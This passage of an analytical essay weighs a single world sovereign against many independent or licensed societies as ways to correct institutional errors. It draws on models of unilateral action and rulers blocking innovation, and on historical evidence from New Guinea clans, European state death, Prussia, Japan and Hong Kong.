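A single authority could get the same 65% chance by considering the idea afresh ten times. Ferdinand and Isabella, for example, changed their minds. But if each fresh hearing had to wait for a new ruler, an idea would on average need ten reigns, compared with one or two if ten states judged it at once. A bureaucracy that follows precedent might never reconsider it.

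The benefit of having many authorities depends on their judging independently. If all ten take their opinion from the same church or the same experts, they will all decide the same way, and the chance that at least one approves falls back to 10%. If they copy a common opinion half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the chance is about 38%, which is what four or five independent authorities would give. Hume's remark about the medieval Church applies here, as does Hanson's complaint that the elites of nearly two hundred states now think alike. The number of independent judges in the world today may be far smaller than the number of governments.

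Licensed societies can also judge independently. If ten of them decide for themselves, the chance that at least one tries the idea is again 65%, but the sovereign can then stop it. If the sovereign blocks half of the ideas that get this far, the chance that an idea is tried and allowed to continue falls to about 33%, which is still three times the chance if the sovereign alone decided everything. Licensed diversity does worse than the sovereign deciding alone only when the sovereign stops more than about 85% of what its societies try. A successful trial might make the sovereign more lenient, because it has seen the idea work, or less lenient, because the idea has gained supporters.

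### Harmful ideas get through the same way

The strongest reply uses the same formula. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but each one's estimate of the step's value includes a random error. If the step is harmful and each member has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* members takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member's estimate is usually further from the true value in a larger group.

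In the paper's main example, the true value of the step is −1, and each member's estimate of it has an error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then mistakes the step for a beneficial one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50% with four members and over 80% with ten. One of the paper's real cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, and the release required only one person who thought it harmless.

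A single decision-maker removes this bias. Bostrom and colleagues find that letting only the tallest member of the group decide avoids most of the losses, even though height has nothing to do with judgement. A world sovereign would work like a permanent version of this rule. But the rule does nothing to correct the chosen person's own errors. A majority vote does better in their model, and comes close to what a group that knew the true value would achieve.

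But the two calculations start from different assumptions about the judges. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are as likely to be too favourable as too harsh. The argument for many patrons assumes that each authority rejects nine good ideas in ten. If ten such authorities decided by majority vote, a good idea would need six votes and would pass about once in 7,000 attempts. If each authority had a veto, it would pass even less often. Bostrom and colleagues treat the lone veto as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone.

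Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support a rule of deferring to the group, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that they benefited from more unilateral action, which would not show that more of it is good today.

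The comparison between one authority and many is more balanced if authorities have some ability to tell good ideas from harmful ones. Suppose each independently rejects 90% of good ideas and 99% of harmful ones. Going from one authority to ten raises the share of good ideas adopted by at least one authority from 10% to 65%, and the share of harmful ones from 1% to nearly 10%. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless a harmful idea does more than about six times as much damage as a good one does good.

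That ratio depends on whether the damage stays where it started. A bad school system hurts the country that adopts it, and its neighbours can see the result and avoid it. But in another example from Bostrom and colleagues, any one of twenty countries could cool the whole planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. The case for a common authority is strong for steps like this but much weaker for most laws and customs, so the arithmetic supports a sovereign with a narrow remit better than one that approves everything.

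### When rulers block change

The discussion so far has assumed an honest sovereign who makes mistakes. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why a ruler would block a change he knows to be good. Growth gives him more to tax, so he should normally welcome it. But a new technology or institution can also enrich his opponents or weaken the arrangements that keep him in power, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

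In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt an innovation, and the citizens then decide whether to replace him. They prefer a ruler who makes them richer, but replacing one has a cost, which varies unpredictably and tends to be lower after an innovation. The ruler compares his chance of survival with and without the innovation, weighting each by the revenue he would collect. The figures below apply their equations to illustrative numbers, with an innovation that raises output by 10%. The last two columns give his chance of survival multiplied by his revenue, with present revenue as 1.

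| Ruler's position | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over challengers | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Fairly secure | 85% | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Completely secure | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The weak ruler adopts the innovation because citizens will probably remove him if he doesn't. The completely secure ruler adopts it because he has nothing to fear and will collect the extra revenue. The fairly secure ruler blocks it because he would give up certain survival for a 10% gain.

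The threat of invasion can lead the ruler to adopt an innovation he would otherwise block. Suppose that a richer country is easier to defend, so that he escapes invasion with probability 55% if he adopts the innovation and 50% if he blocks it. Multiplying the middle row by these probabilities gives 0.51 for adopting and 0.50 for blocking, so he now adopts. A ruler whose survival would drop to 70% after the innovation would still block it.

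In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers also block innovation more when office brings them large privileges that growth would not increase, such as feudal rents. They use the model to argue that in the nineteenth century the British aristocracy, and later the German one, was secure enough to tolerate industry, while the Russian and Austrian rulers had the power to obstruct it and reason to fear it. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, manufacturing output per head rose between 1750 and 1913 from 10 to 115 in Britain and from 8 to 85 in Germany, but only from 7 to 32 in Austria-Hungary and from 6 to 20 in Russia.

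They call these readings speculative. They have no independent measure of how secure each elite was, so they risk calling the British aristocracy secure only because it survived. Britain and Germany also had powerful rivals throughout, so neither shows how a secure ruler would behave without rivals.

### A sovereign with no rival

If no outside power can invade, the ruler's decision depends entirely on his security at home. Bostrom's singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, which seems to put it in the bottom row of the table. A completely secure ruler has no reason to fear a thriving society, so in that case the critics' claim would be wrong.

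But a ruler may be secure because no innovation could dislodge him, or because he stops dangerous innovations early. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both, but the second ruler belongs in the middle row, since he is certain to survive only as long as he keeps blocking. The people who run a singleton may also be less secure than the singleton itself. A world government might be permanent while its ministers, who would decide whether to veto a variant, could still lose office to reformers who pointed to a successful province. They would have a great deal to lose, since nobody outside could offer them a comparable position or a refuge.

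In a footnote on China, Hume argued that fear of rebellion made the emperor govern by general laws. The emperor had few dangerous neighbours, so he neglected his army, which became too weak to put down a general revolt. Hume thought such a monarchy might be the best of all governments if it could defend itself against foreigners, which a world sovereign would not need to do. But his argument fails for a sovereign that keeps strong forces to deal with threats at home. Even an emperor who fears revolt and governs mildly may still block anything that might cause one.

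Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, from 1603 to 1868, is probably the closest historical case. It faced little outside threat for most of that time, and its more than 250 domains ran their own administrations and often issued their own paper money. The shoguns could move a lord or confiscate his domain. They limited each lord to one castle and in 1635 forbade lords to build large ships. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the regime's caution about trade and change as an attempt to preserve itself. The shogunate lifted the ship ban in 1853, within months of an American fleet's arrival. Fifteen years later, an alliance led by two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogunate. The shoguns had allowed much variety for two and a half centuries, but they had reason to fear successful domains.

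A sovereign could promise in a constitution not to interfere. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that such a promise would probably not last, because central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, particularly in crises. The essay acknowledges that federalism has still kept these governments less centralised than they might have been.

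### Hong Kong's licence

Hong Kong is a recent example of licensed diversity. Britain returned it to China in 1997 under the formula "one country, two systems". The two governments had agreed in 1984 that its capitalist system and way of life would stay unchanged for fifty years. Hong Kong kept its own courts, currency, taxes and civil liberties, while Beijing took charge of defence and foreign affairs. China's State Council stated in a 2014 white paper that Hong Kong's autonomy "comes solely from the authorization by the central leadership".

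In 2019 a bill that would have allowed extradition from Hong Kong to mainland China set off months of mass protests, some of them violent. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils on a record turnout. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law on the city, with penalties of up to life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. In 2021 Beijing changed the rules for electing Hong Kong's legislature. Voters now directly choose 20 of its 90 members, where they had chosen at least half of 70, and a committee vets every candidate.

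Beijing's stated reasons are security and order. Chinese officials point out that the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, required the city to pass its own security law, and that it had failed to do so for 23 years. They say that rioters had attacked the legislature and paralysed parts of the city, that some protesters wanted independence, and that foreign governments were encouraging them. They argue that no country would tolerate such a gap in its security laws, and that the measures rescued "one country, two systems" by restoring stability. Xi Jinping said in 2022 that there was no reason to change the arrangement and that it should continue for a long time.

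Critics answer that criminal law already covered the violence, and that the new offences are vague enough to punish ordinary opposition. They note that Beijing rewrote the election rules after its opponents won by a wide margin. The British government declared in 2021 that China was in continuing non-compliance with the 1984 agreement. Beijing regards Hong Kong as an internal matter in which Britain has no say.

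Both accounts are compatible with the replacement effect. Beijing left Hong Kong's low taxes, separate currency and most of its commercial law in place, and mainland officials had earlier copied some of its economic methods, including its system of leasing public land. Beijing narrowed the part of the licence that could have produced an elected government it did not control. The case therefore shows a sovereign that let a variant succeed economically but stopped it from becoming a political alternative, rather than one that suppressed success in general.

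The protesters and Beijing dispute whether Hong Kong's politics were succeeding in 2019. The protesters saw a society learning to govern itself, while Beijing saw one losing control of its streets. Between independent states, neither side's view would have settled the matter for the other, but a sovereign's view settles it for its own licensee.

China also has rivals, and they affected what happened next. The United States withdrew Hong Kong's special trade treatment, but this did not change Beijing's mind. Britain opened a route to settlement for many Hong Kong residents in January 2021, and more than 150,000 people have used it to move there. They could leave because Britain was outside Beijing's control. Under a world sovereign, people in their position could move only to another society licensed by the same authority.

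## How often, and how fast, did losing to rivals remove bad institutions?

The case against a single sovereign also depends on how well competition works without one. Critics say that societies with bad institutions lose to their neighbours and disappear. Anthropologists and historians have counted such disappearances, and their counts give a rough idea of how long a better institution would take to replace a worse one this way.

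### Clans in New Guinea

In the New Guinea highlands, small groups fought one another well into the twentieth century without any government above them. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) collects ethnographers' records of how many groups an area had and how many of them broke up over a known period. It converts these losses into a rate per 25-year generation. For example, if a third of the clans in a district break up in fifty years, the rate is about 17% per generation.

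Peter Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that group extinction rates in New Guinea ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%. The Mae Enga lost 18% of their clans in a generation, and about 35% of their men died of war-related causes.

A clan typically went extinct by losing a war with a neighbour, after which most of its people scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, notes that victors elsewhere have often absorbed the people they defeated. An institution can therefore disappear while the people who lived under it survive.

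The rates measure how often clans broke up, but not why. A clan may have lost because it was small, or because its allies stayed at home. The rates therefore don't show that the losers had worse institutions than the winners.

### How long extinction takes

Suppose that only groups lacking some useful trait break up, which is the best case for the critics. Let *p* be the share of groups that have the trait, and *d* the fraction of the other groups that break up in each generation. The odds of the trait (groups with it divided by groups without it) are *p*/(1 − *p*) before the breakups and *p*/[(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)] after them. The surviving groups then split to replace those lost. If groups with and without the trait split at the same rate, this doesn't change the odds, so each generation multiplies them by 1/(1 − *d*).

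For the trait to go from 1% of groups to 99%, the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. At *d* = 0.1, each generation multiplies the odds by 1.11, so the change takes about 87 generations.

| Share of groups without the trait that break up per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest New Guinea rate) | 570 | 14,200 |
| 10% | 87 | 2,200 |
| 16.7% (median New Guinea rate) | 50 | 1,300 |
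| 31.3% (highest New Guinea rate) | 24 | 600 |

How long a trait takes to spread depends heavily on how common it is at the start. At the median rate, a trait already present in 10% of groups takes about 600 years to reach 90%. Smith, citing Soltis and colleagues, says a trait takes more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups.

These times are longer if groups with the trait also break up through bad luck. If 10% of them break up each generation and 20% of groups without it do, the ratio of groups with the trait to groups without it grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, per generation. The trait then takes about 1,950 years to spread from 1% to 99% of groups, compared with about 1,030 if groups with it never broke up. By then the trait may well have stopped being useful.

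Clans died out often, tribes less often, and language groups very rarely. Turchin points out that the island has more than 1,000 languages, which could hardly have survived if whole language groups had often destroyed one another. Fighting between clans could select among customs that differed from clan to clan, but it could do little to remove a harmful custom that every clan in a language group shared. Turchin's explanation is that mountains and forests kept wars small. On open grassland such as the Eurasian steppe, one people after another spread its language over thousands of kilometres.

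Conquest has sometimes removed whole ways of life. According to Smith, irrefutable evidence shows that larger and better organised groups displaced smaller ones with simpler technology, as in the spread of farming and the colonisation of the Americas. In these cases the difference in power was enormous. A slightly better rule for settling disputes or sharing water would give a group a much smaller advantage, so the rule would spread slowly if it spread only as groups without it died out.

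### Copying better-off neighbours

Boyd and Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002) models a faster way for norms to spread. People compare themselves with others, mostly in their own group but sometimes in neighbouring groups, and tend to copy those who are doing better.

The difficulty is that a norm can be good for a group and still be bad for the first person who adopts it. Jason Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, describes a version of the model about drinking, which some people do despite the long-term harm. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the mechanism works. In a lenient village, people resent anyone who reproaches drinkers. In a strict village, they disapprove of the drinkers. Let a person's general success be:

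- 10 for someone who follows the lenient norm in a lenient village, and 8 for a lone reformer there
- 14 for someone who follows the strict norm in a strict village, and 12 for a lone dissenter there

Nobody in the lenient village gains by reforming alone, so an isolated village would stay lenient. But a villager who looks across the border sees people with 14 when he has 10, and he may copy them. He then drops to 8 at home, and some of the people who tried the strict norm give it up. Once more than half the village has changed, the strict do better than the lenient even at home, so they have reason to keep the norm.

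Whether the village gets that far depends on how often its people compare themselves with people in the strict village. Suppose the chance of copying someone rises in proportion to how much better off that person is, and the four scores above change steadily into one another as reformers become more common. The strict norm then takes over if more than about 7% of comparisons are with the strict village. Below that, reformers remain a minority. Once the village has changed, its own neighbours can compare themselves with it, and the norm can spread to them. How long this takes depends on how quickly people copy, and no group has to break up.

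Copying also lets a group combine what others have discovered. A village between two successful neighbours can take a marriage rule from one and an irrigation rule from the other. If institutions spread only by extinction, a group with one good rule and one bad rule either keeps both or loses both.

Collins asks whether this process should be called group selection, since people copy for their own advantage. Whatever we call it, people have to know how their neighbours live and be free to copy them. Societies licensed by a sovereign could meet both conditions.

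Some practices are hard to copy, though. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs, the local name for groups of fishers who share a stretch of water. Neighbouring gangs can see a boat's antenna and imitate its use of radio. A good bookkeeping system is invisible from outside, so it might never spread by imitation, but it could still become common if gangs without it tended to fail. Extinction has an advantage over imitation where nobody can see what makes a group successful, the situation Alchian described among firms.

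Groups also improve their rules with no rival to copy or fear. Smith describes how the fishing village of Alanya in Turkey was exhausting its stocks in the 1970s. After a decade of trial and error, the villagers found a way to allocate fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. Water users in California similarly worked out rules for sharing groundwater, which nearby districts later borrowed. These changes took years or decades and happened inside countries with a single national government. Both groups did have a great deal at stake, because they would have suffered if the fish or water had run out.

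### Which states died?

States are closer than clans to the societies that a world sovereign might license. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Linda Kinstler's Hebrew essay *How States Die* (2026) gives Fazal's total as 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000, most of them violent. The list Fazal used leaves out Indigenous nations, and she writes that including them would greatly raise the frequency of state death in North America and Australia.

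States almost stopped eliminating one another by force after 1945. Fazal credits an international norm against conquest, backed by the United States, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Independent states thus rescued Kuwait as critics expect a sovereign to rescue its failing members, although Kuwait's military defeat is weak evidence of how well it was governed.

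If rivalry removed bad institutions, badly run states should have died more often than well-run ones. Fazal gives more weight to geography. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were most at risk because each rival feared that the other would seize the buffer, and neither could convincingly promise to leave it alone. Fazal found only a weak connection between a state's power and its survival.

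An earlier case shows that losing to rivals can end a reform instead of prompting one. Poland, which had a notoriously weak government, adopted a reforming constitution in May 1791. Russia invaded the following year with the support of Polish nobles who opposed the reform, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Poland's old institutions had made it vulnerable, but the attack came when it was trying to correct them. Rivals have no formal veto over each other's reforms, but strong neighbours can sometimes block them by force.

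In *How States Die*, Douglas Lemke also counts bodies that controlled territory but may have lacked diplomatic recognition. He finds no relationship between a state's strength and its death, and that states that win conflicts do not tend to last longer. According to a note on the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), defeat does increase the risk of death. Both findings can hold if war removes some losers without helping the winners last longer.

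None of these studies directly measures how good a state's institutions were. They weaken the claim that strong states survive, which differs from the claim that well-governed states survive, because a well-governed state may be weak simply because it is small.

### The decline of the Hanseatic League

Institutions can lose to rivals without anyone conquering the people who use them. Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) compares three kinds of political organisation in late medieval Europe: Italian city-states, territorial states such as France, and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League in northern Germany and the Baltic. Spruyt thinks territorial states won only partly because they were better at war, which historians had often supposed was the reason.

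The League had no ruler who could bind its members. Towns could enjoy its privileges while avoiding its costs, and each kept its own weights and coins. Foreign governments could not be sure which towns a treaty covered, and the League declined to give England a full list. A king could make promises for his whole territory and punish subjects who broke them. Other rulers preferred to deal with governments like their own, and towns and princes found reasons to join or imitate them.

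The Hanseatic League held its last general assembly in 1669, about three centuries after its peak. Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen did well as self-governing cities after the League disappeared, and Hamburg and Bremen are still states within Germany.

The Italian city-states lasted much longer than we would expect if war alone had decided which states survived. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) examines European states from 1100 to 1790 and finds that small ones kept thriving well into the period when large territorial states had supposedly replaced them. It offers an economic explanation: because towns grew faster in some places than in others, political authority stayed fragmented in some regions while large states formed elsewhere.

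### What happened to cities that changed rulers

*Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for the critics. It combines maps of European borders, ten for each year, with the populations of 2,182 cities between 1000 and 1850. States disappeared often in this period. Schönholzer writes in *The entrepreneurial state* (Works in Progress, 2023) that the average state with at least one city survived for less than a century. If states disappeared at a constant rate, more than a fifth would be lost in each 25-year generation, somewhat above the median for New Guinea clans. Some of these disappearances were mergers, however. For example, the maps treat England as ending when it united with Scotland.

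A change of ruler harms a city through fighting and disruption, but the new government may be better or worse than the old one. Schönholzer and Weese separate these effects by comparing cities that soon returned to their old rulers with cities that stayed under new ones for longer. During the Thirty Years' War, Prague passed from the Habsburgs to Sweden and back within two years, so its losses reflect the disruption. Nancy came under French rule for decades, so its later growth also reflects the difference between French government and the government it replaced.

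In cities that changed hands at most twice, the first change reduced the population by about 29%, and recovery took until the next count, usually 50 or 100 years later. If the change put a different state in power for good, it also raised the population by about 24%, and this gain lasted. Across all cities the immediate effects were smaller. Disruption reduced the population by 11%, and having a new ruler raised it by about 7%. A better government therefore needed time to make up for the initial loss.

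Schönholzer and Weese then estimate how good each state was for its cities by comparing the same city under different states. They borrow the method from labour economics, where researchers judge firms by how the same worker's pay changes between employers. On average, a city that changed states moved to one that was 8.7% better, measured by the state's effect on city population. About half of this gain came from better states taking cities from worse ones. The rest came from new states, which tended to be better than those that vanished.

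This supports the claim that rivalry corrects errors, but the correction was slow. The data contain 2,917 cases of a city changing states, about 1.3 per city. If better states displacing worse ones added roughly 4% to a city's population each time, they raised the average city's population by about 5% over several centuries. Including the improvement in the available states would roughly double that figure.

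Some of the results are statistically fragile. The 8.7% improvement is significant at the 5% level under one way of calculating the uncertainty, but only at the 10% level under another. Conquerors may also have chosen cities that were about to grow, though Schönholzer and Weese find no sign of this. Cities that changed hands had previously been growing at the same rate as others. The results are similar among only those cities that changed rulers in large groups, where a single city's prospects are unlikely to have determined the change.

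British cities benefited most from changes of state, while southern European cities suffered the most harm and got no better rulers. Each further change brought a smaller benefit but no less disruption, and from the third change onwards the harm began to outweigh the benefits.

City size measures prosperity and the power to attract people, so an error here means a failure to grow. States with more active parliaments and stronger public finances tended to do better by this measure, though these are correlations among a small number of states.

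The estimates also leave out any improvements a ruler made to avoid losing a city, because these don't appear as changes on the map. Schönholzer and Weese acknowledge that their method misses benefits to cities that never changed hands. In his essay, Schönholzer writes that Europe gained enormously because states could copy each other's innovations without annexation.

### Reform after defeat in Prussia and Japan

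Prussia is a well-documented case of a state that lost badly and changed course. Napoleon destroyed its army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806, and the peace of 1807 took about half its territory. King Frederick William III kept his throne, partly because the Russian emperor interceded for him. Over the next few years his ministers abolished serfdom, gave towns elected councils and ended most guild monopolies. Army reformers opened the officer corps to educated commoners, and Prussia introduced general conscription in 1813–14. The reformers took some ideas from France but wanted to bring in the changes by royal decree rather than revolution. By 1815 Prussia was among the powers that had defeated Napoleon.

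The whole sequence took nine years, and the state and its dynasty survived. The reforms were incomplete. Many peasants had to give their former lords part of their land to gain full ownership of the rest, and the king never granted the constitution he had promised. Still, Prussia removed several institutions much faster than any of the extinction rates above would predict.

Japan responded to foreign threats without first being conquered. Its leaders knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and after the American fleet arrived in 1853 they had to accept treaties that limited Japan's control over its tariffs and over foreigners on its soil. British ships bombarded the capital of the Satsuma domain in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries defeated the shore batteries of the Chōshū domain in 1864. Both domains learned from these attacks. They acquired Western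 weapons, sought Western knowledge and later overthrew the shogun.

The government that took power in Japan in 1868 abolished the domains in 1871, announced compulsory schooling in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. It ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876. A large delegation spent almost two years studying institutions in America and Europe, and officials copied selectively. The navy followed Britain's example, the army moved from a French model to a German one, and the constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's. Japan recovered legal authority over foreigners in 1899 and full control of its tariffs in 1911.

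Japanese rivals removed the shogunate after a civil war, and the country's population and territory stayed largely intact. The important loss fell on a ruling group, though one could still call this a case of defeat removing a bad institution.

Prussia and Japan are well known because they succeeded. The Ottoman Empire also lost wars and spent much of the nineteenth century reforming its army, laws and schools on European lines, yet it broke up after the First World War. China's Qing dynasty built arsenals and shipyards after its defeats by Britain and France, then lost to Japan in 1895 and fell in 1912. A defeated government has a reason to change, but it may not know what to change or have the power to change it.

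### Did fear drive the copying?

If states corrected their errors mainly by copying one another, licensed societies look less different from rival states, because a sovereign could let its societies observe one another and adopt whatever worked. States today rarely cease to exist, so it would be odd to reject licensed diversity because its members rarely do.

Critics can answer that fear of defeat made governments copy their rivals. Works in Progress describes how parliaments spread from medieval Spain to the rest of western Europe, partly because they helped rulers raise money to fight. Other states had to adapt to survive. Prussian officials had begun freeing peasants on royal estates before Prussia's defeat in 1806, but peasants on the lords' private estates were freed only after it. On this view, a system can depend on states being destroyed even if this rarely happens, because the threat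 makes other states reform.

The answer also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how rulers weigh reforms, in which a foreign threat can make a reform worthwhile despite its danger at home. But the answer is harder to prove from the cases, because a government that reforms after a defeat has also learned that its methods were bad, and has often seen its internal opponents discredited. Prussia's defeat had all these effects at once, so we cannot tell from the timing of its reforms how much fear contributed.

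Governments copy some things without fearing invasion. France introduced value-added tax in 1954, and more than 170 countries now have one. Finance ministries wanted the revenue, and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund recommended the tax. The villagers of Alanya had no enemy either. In both cases, though, the people who chose the change expected to benefit fairly soon.

Ending serfdom and abolishing samurai stipends were different because they took income or privileges from groups the old regimes had relied on. Fear of a foreign power probably matters most for changes of this kind. Conquest was rare after 1945, but some governments still had good reason to fear it. South Korea and Taiwan both took land from landlords and sold it cheaply to tenants around 1950, while facing communist rivals who had promised land to the poor. Fear was again only one of several causes, since American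 advisers also pressed for these reforms, and Taiwan's government had come from the mainland and owed little to local landlords.

The critics' answer therefore has some force, but a threat keeps governments alert only if they believe in it, and for most states the danger of conquest has been remote for decades. Critics who rely on that danger to force unwelcome reforms are defending a more violent world than today's.

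## What does real rivalry cost, and does it reward good societies?

Fear of conquest made some governments reform, but the wars that sustained this fear were expensive. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, reports that the major powers of early modern Europe spent about 40 to 80% of their budgets directly on armies and navies. In France during the Thirty Years' War, the share reached 95%, counting subsidies to allies and the debts of earlier wars. The principal powers were at war 71% of the time between 1550 and 1600, and 29% between 1750 and 1800. According to an Arab News review of Hoffman's later book, warfare in the 1780s consumed more than 7% of France's gross domestic product and 12% of Britain's.

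### War as a tournament

Hoffman models these wars as a tournament in which two rulers compete for a prize, such as territory, a trade monopoly or glory, and the loser gets nothing. A ruler who wants to compete first pays a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system. He then decides how many resources to put into the war, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total that the two rulers mobilise. Mobilising is politically difficult, because subjects resist taxes and conscription and nobles resist losing revenue to the crown.

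Let *P* be the value of the prize, *b* the fixed cost, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the political cost of each unit of resources to the two rulers, with *c*₁ the lower. Both go to war if

*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

If the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers have political costs of 1, the right-hand side is 40, so they fight. In equilibrium, each spends 25 on the war on top of the fixed 10. With an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 50 − 35 = 15. Together they expect to gain 30, and the other 70 of the prize is used up in competing for it. If the second ruler's political costs were three times the first's, the right-hand side would be 160 and he would stay out. So war is more likely between evenly matched rulers, who also compete hardest.

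The rulers could have saved the 70 by dividing the prize peacefully. Hoffman gives two main reasons why they didn't. Glory vanishes if nobody fights for it, and a fortress or a trade monopoly is hard to share. Kings also enjoyed most of the glory while their subjects bore most of the burden. Between 1500 and 1790, no major monarch lost his throne through defeat in battle, except in civil wars. In these wars, the stakes that critics of designed diversity value in real rivalry fell mainly on people who had no say in whether to fight.

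In the model, the ruler with lower political costs, meaning less resistance when he raises money and men, also tends to win. If the second ruler's political costs were one and a half times the first's, the two would still fight, and the first would win 60% of the time. He may meet less resistance because a parliament has agreed to the tax or because his subjects are too frightened to object, and either helps him equally in the war. Military rivalry can therefore favour better government, as it did when it helped parliaments spread, but it can also favour more effective repression.

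Europe's wars most clearly improved military technology. Hoffman argues that rulers learned by using guns, fortifications and armed ships, and that this helped Europeans conquer about 35% of the globe by 1800. Rivalry alone was not enough to produce these improvements. Eighteenth-century India was constantly at war and its armies quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West. The desire for glory was probably not unique to Europe. Hoffman accepts in his article that Asian rulers could be just as obsessed with it, and Turchin, writing about Hoffman's later book, expects sources in other languages to confirm this.

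### Nuclear weapons and the price of elimination

The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people of the Holy Roman Empire, mostly through hunger and disease, but the survivors could rebuild and other countries could draw lessons. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill tens of millions of people within hours. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Lili Xia and colleagues, 2022) estimates that more than five billion could then starve as soot blocked sunlight, though other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

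Eliminating a society corrects an error only if a better one survives. A nuclear-armed state that is losing a war can destroy the winner too, so its rivals have strong reason not to try to conquer it, however badly it governs. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s and has since built nuclear weapons, which make overthrowing it from outside much more dangerous. Nuclear weapons thus protect some failing governments from being eliminated in war, but they also add a continuing risk of catastrophe.

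Selection between groups is so slow that even a small yearly risk becomes serious over the time it takes. Nobody knows the probability of nuclear war, but suppose it were one in a thousand each year. The chance of at least one such war would be about 10% over a century, and about 45% over the 600 years that a useful trait might take to become common at New Guinea's median rate of group extinction.

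Most governments say they would like a world without nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power wants to disarm alone. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives this as one example of a collective action problem, in which separate decisions produce a result that the participants would jointly reject.

### Changes that almost no one chose

Assadi's main subject is what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When this growth led them to fight hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

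Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody had chosen it for humanity. Selection worked as it should, with one way of life displacing another, but it favored the ability to take and hold land rather than health.

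The farmers outnumbered their neighbours while living worse, which illustrates MacAskill's point that higher fertility or faster growth does not make a society morally better. But an evolutionary future need not be bad, and Assadi leaves its value open. Agriculture eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and few people today would wish it undone. Those benefits, however, came thousands of years later and did not influence which side won the land.

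Many modern societies keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, and Assadi suggests that restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels is one. He warns that their apparent freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. It depends partly on wealth far above subsistence, which population growth could erode if economic growth ever stopped. It also depends on technology changing so fast that no set of institutions has time to displace the others before conditions change again.

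Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent powers could agree to avoid them and enforce the agreement. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If each of these has an even chance of happening when the earlier ones have not, the chance that none happens is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If competition always prevails without them, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least that high. Assadi adds that preventing it may be impossible, or may create serious risks of its own. Under a world government, the choice would also belong to its leaders, who might not want what most people want.

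Alexander gave the same worry its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each releases waste that costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. Filtering the waste costs each farm $300 a month, and if they all do it, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. As more owners follow him, everyone's profits fall. Once more than 700 have switched off, the farms still running filters lose money, so the owners who kept filtering are the first to go out of business.

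Alexander thinks competition can wear away anything people value if giving it up brings an advantage. His remedy is a "gardener" above all the competitors, who would protect human values from them. That gardener is a singleton, so the critics' doubts about who would correct it apply to his remedy too.

### Competition between governments

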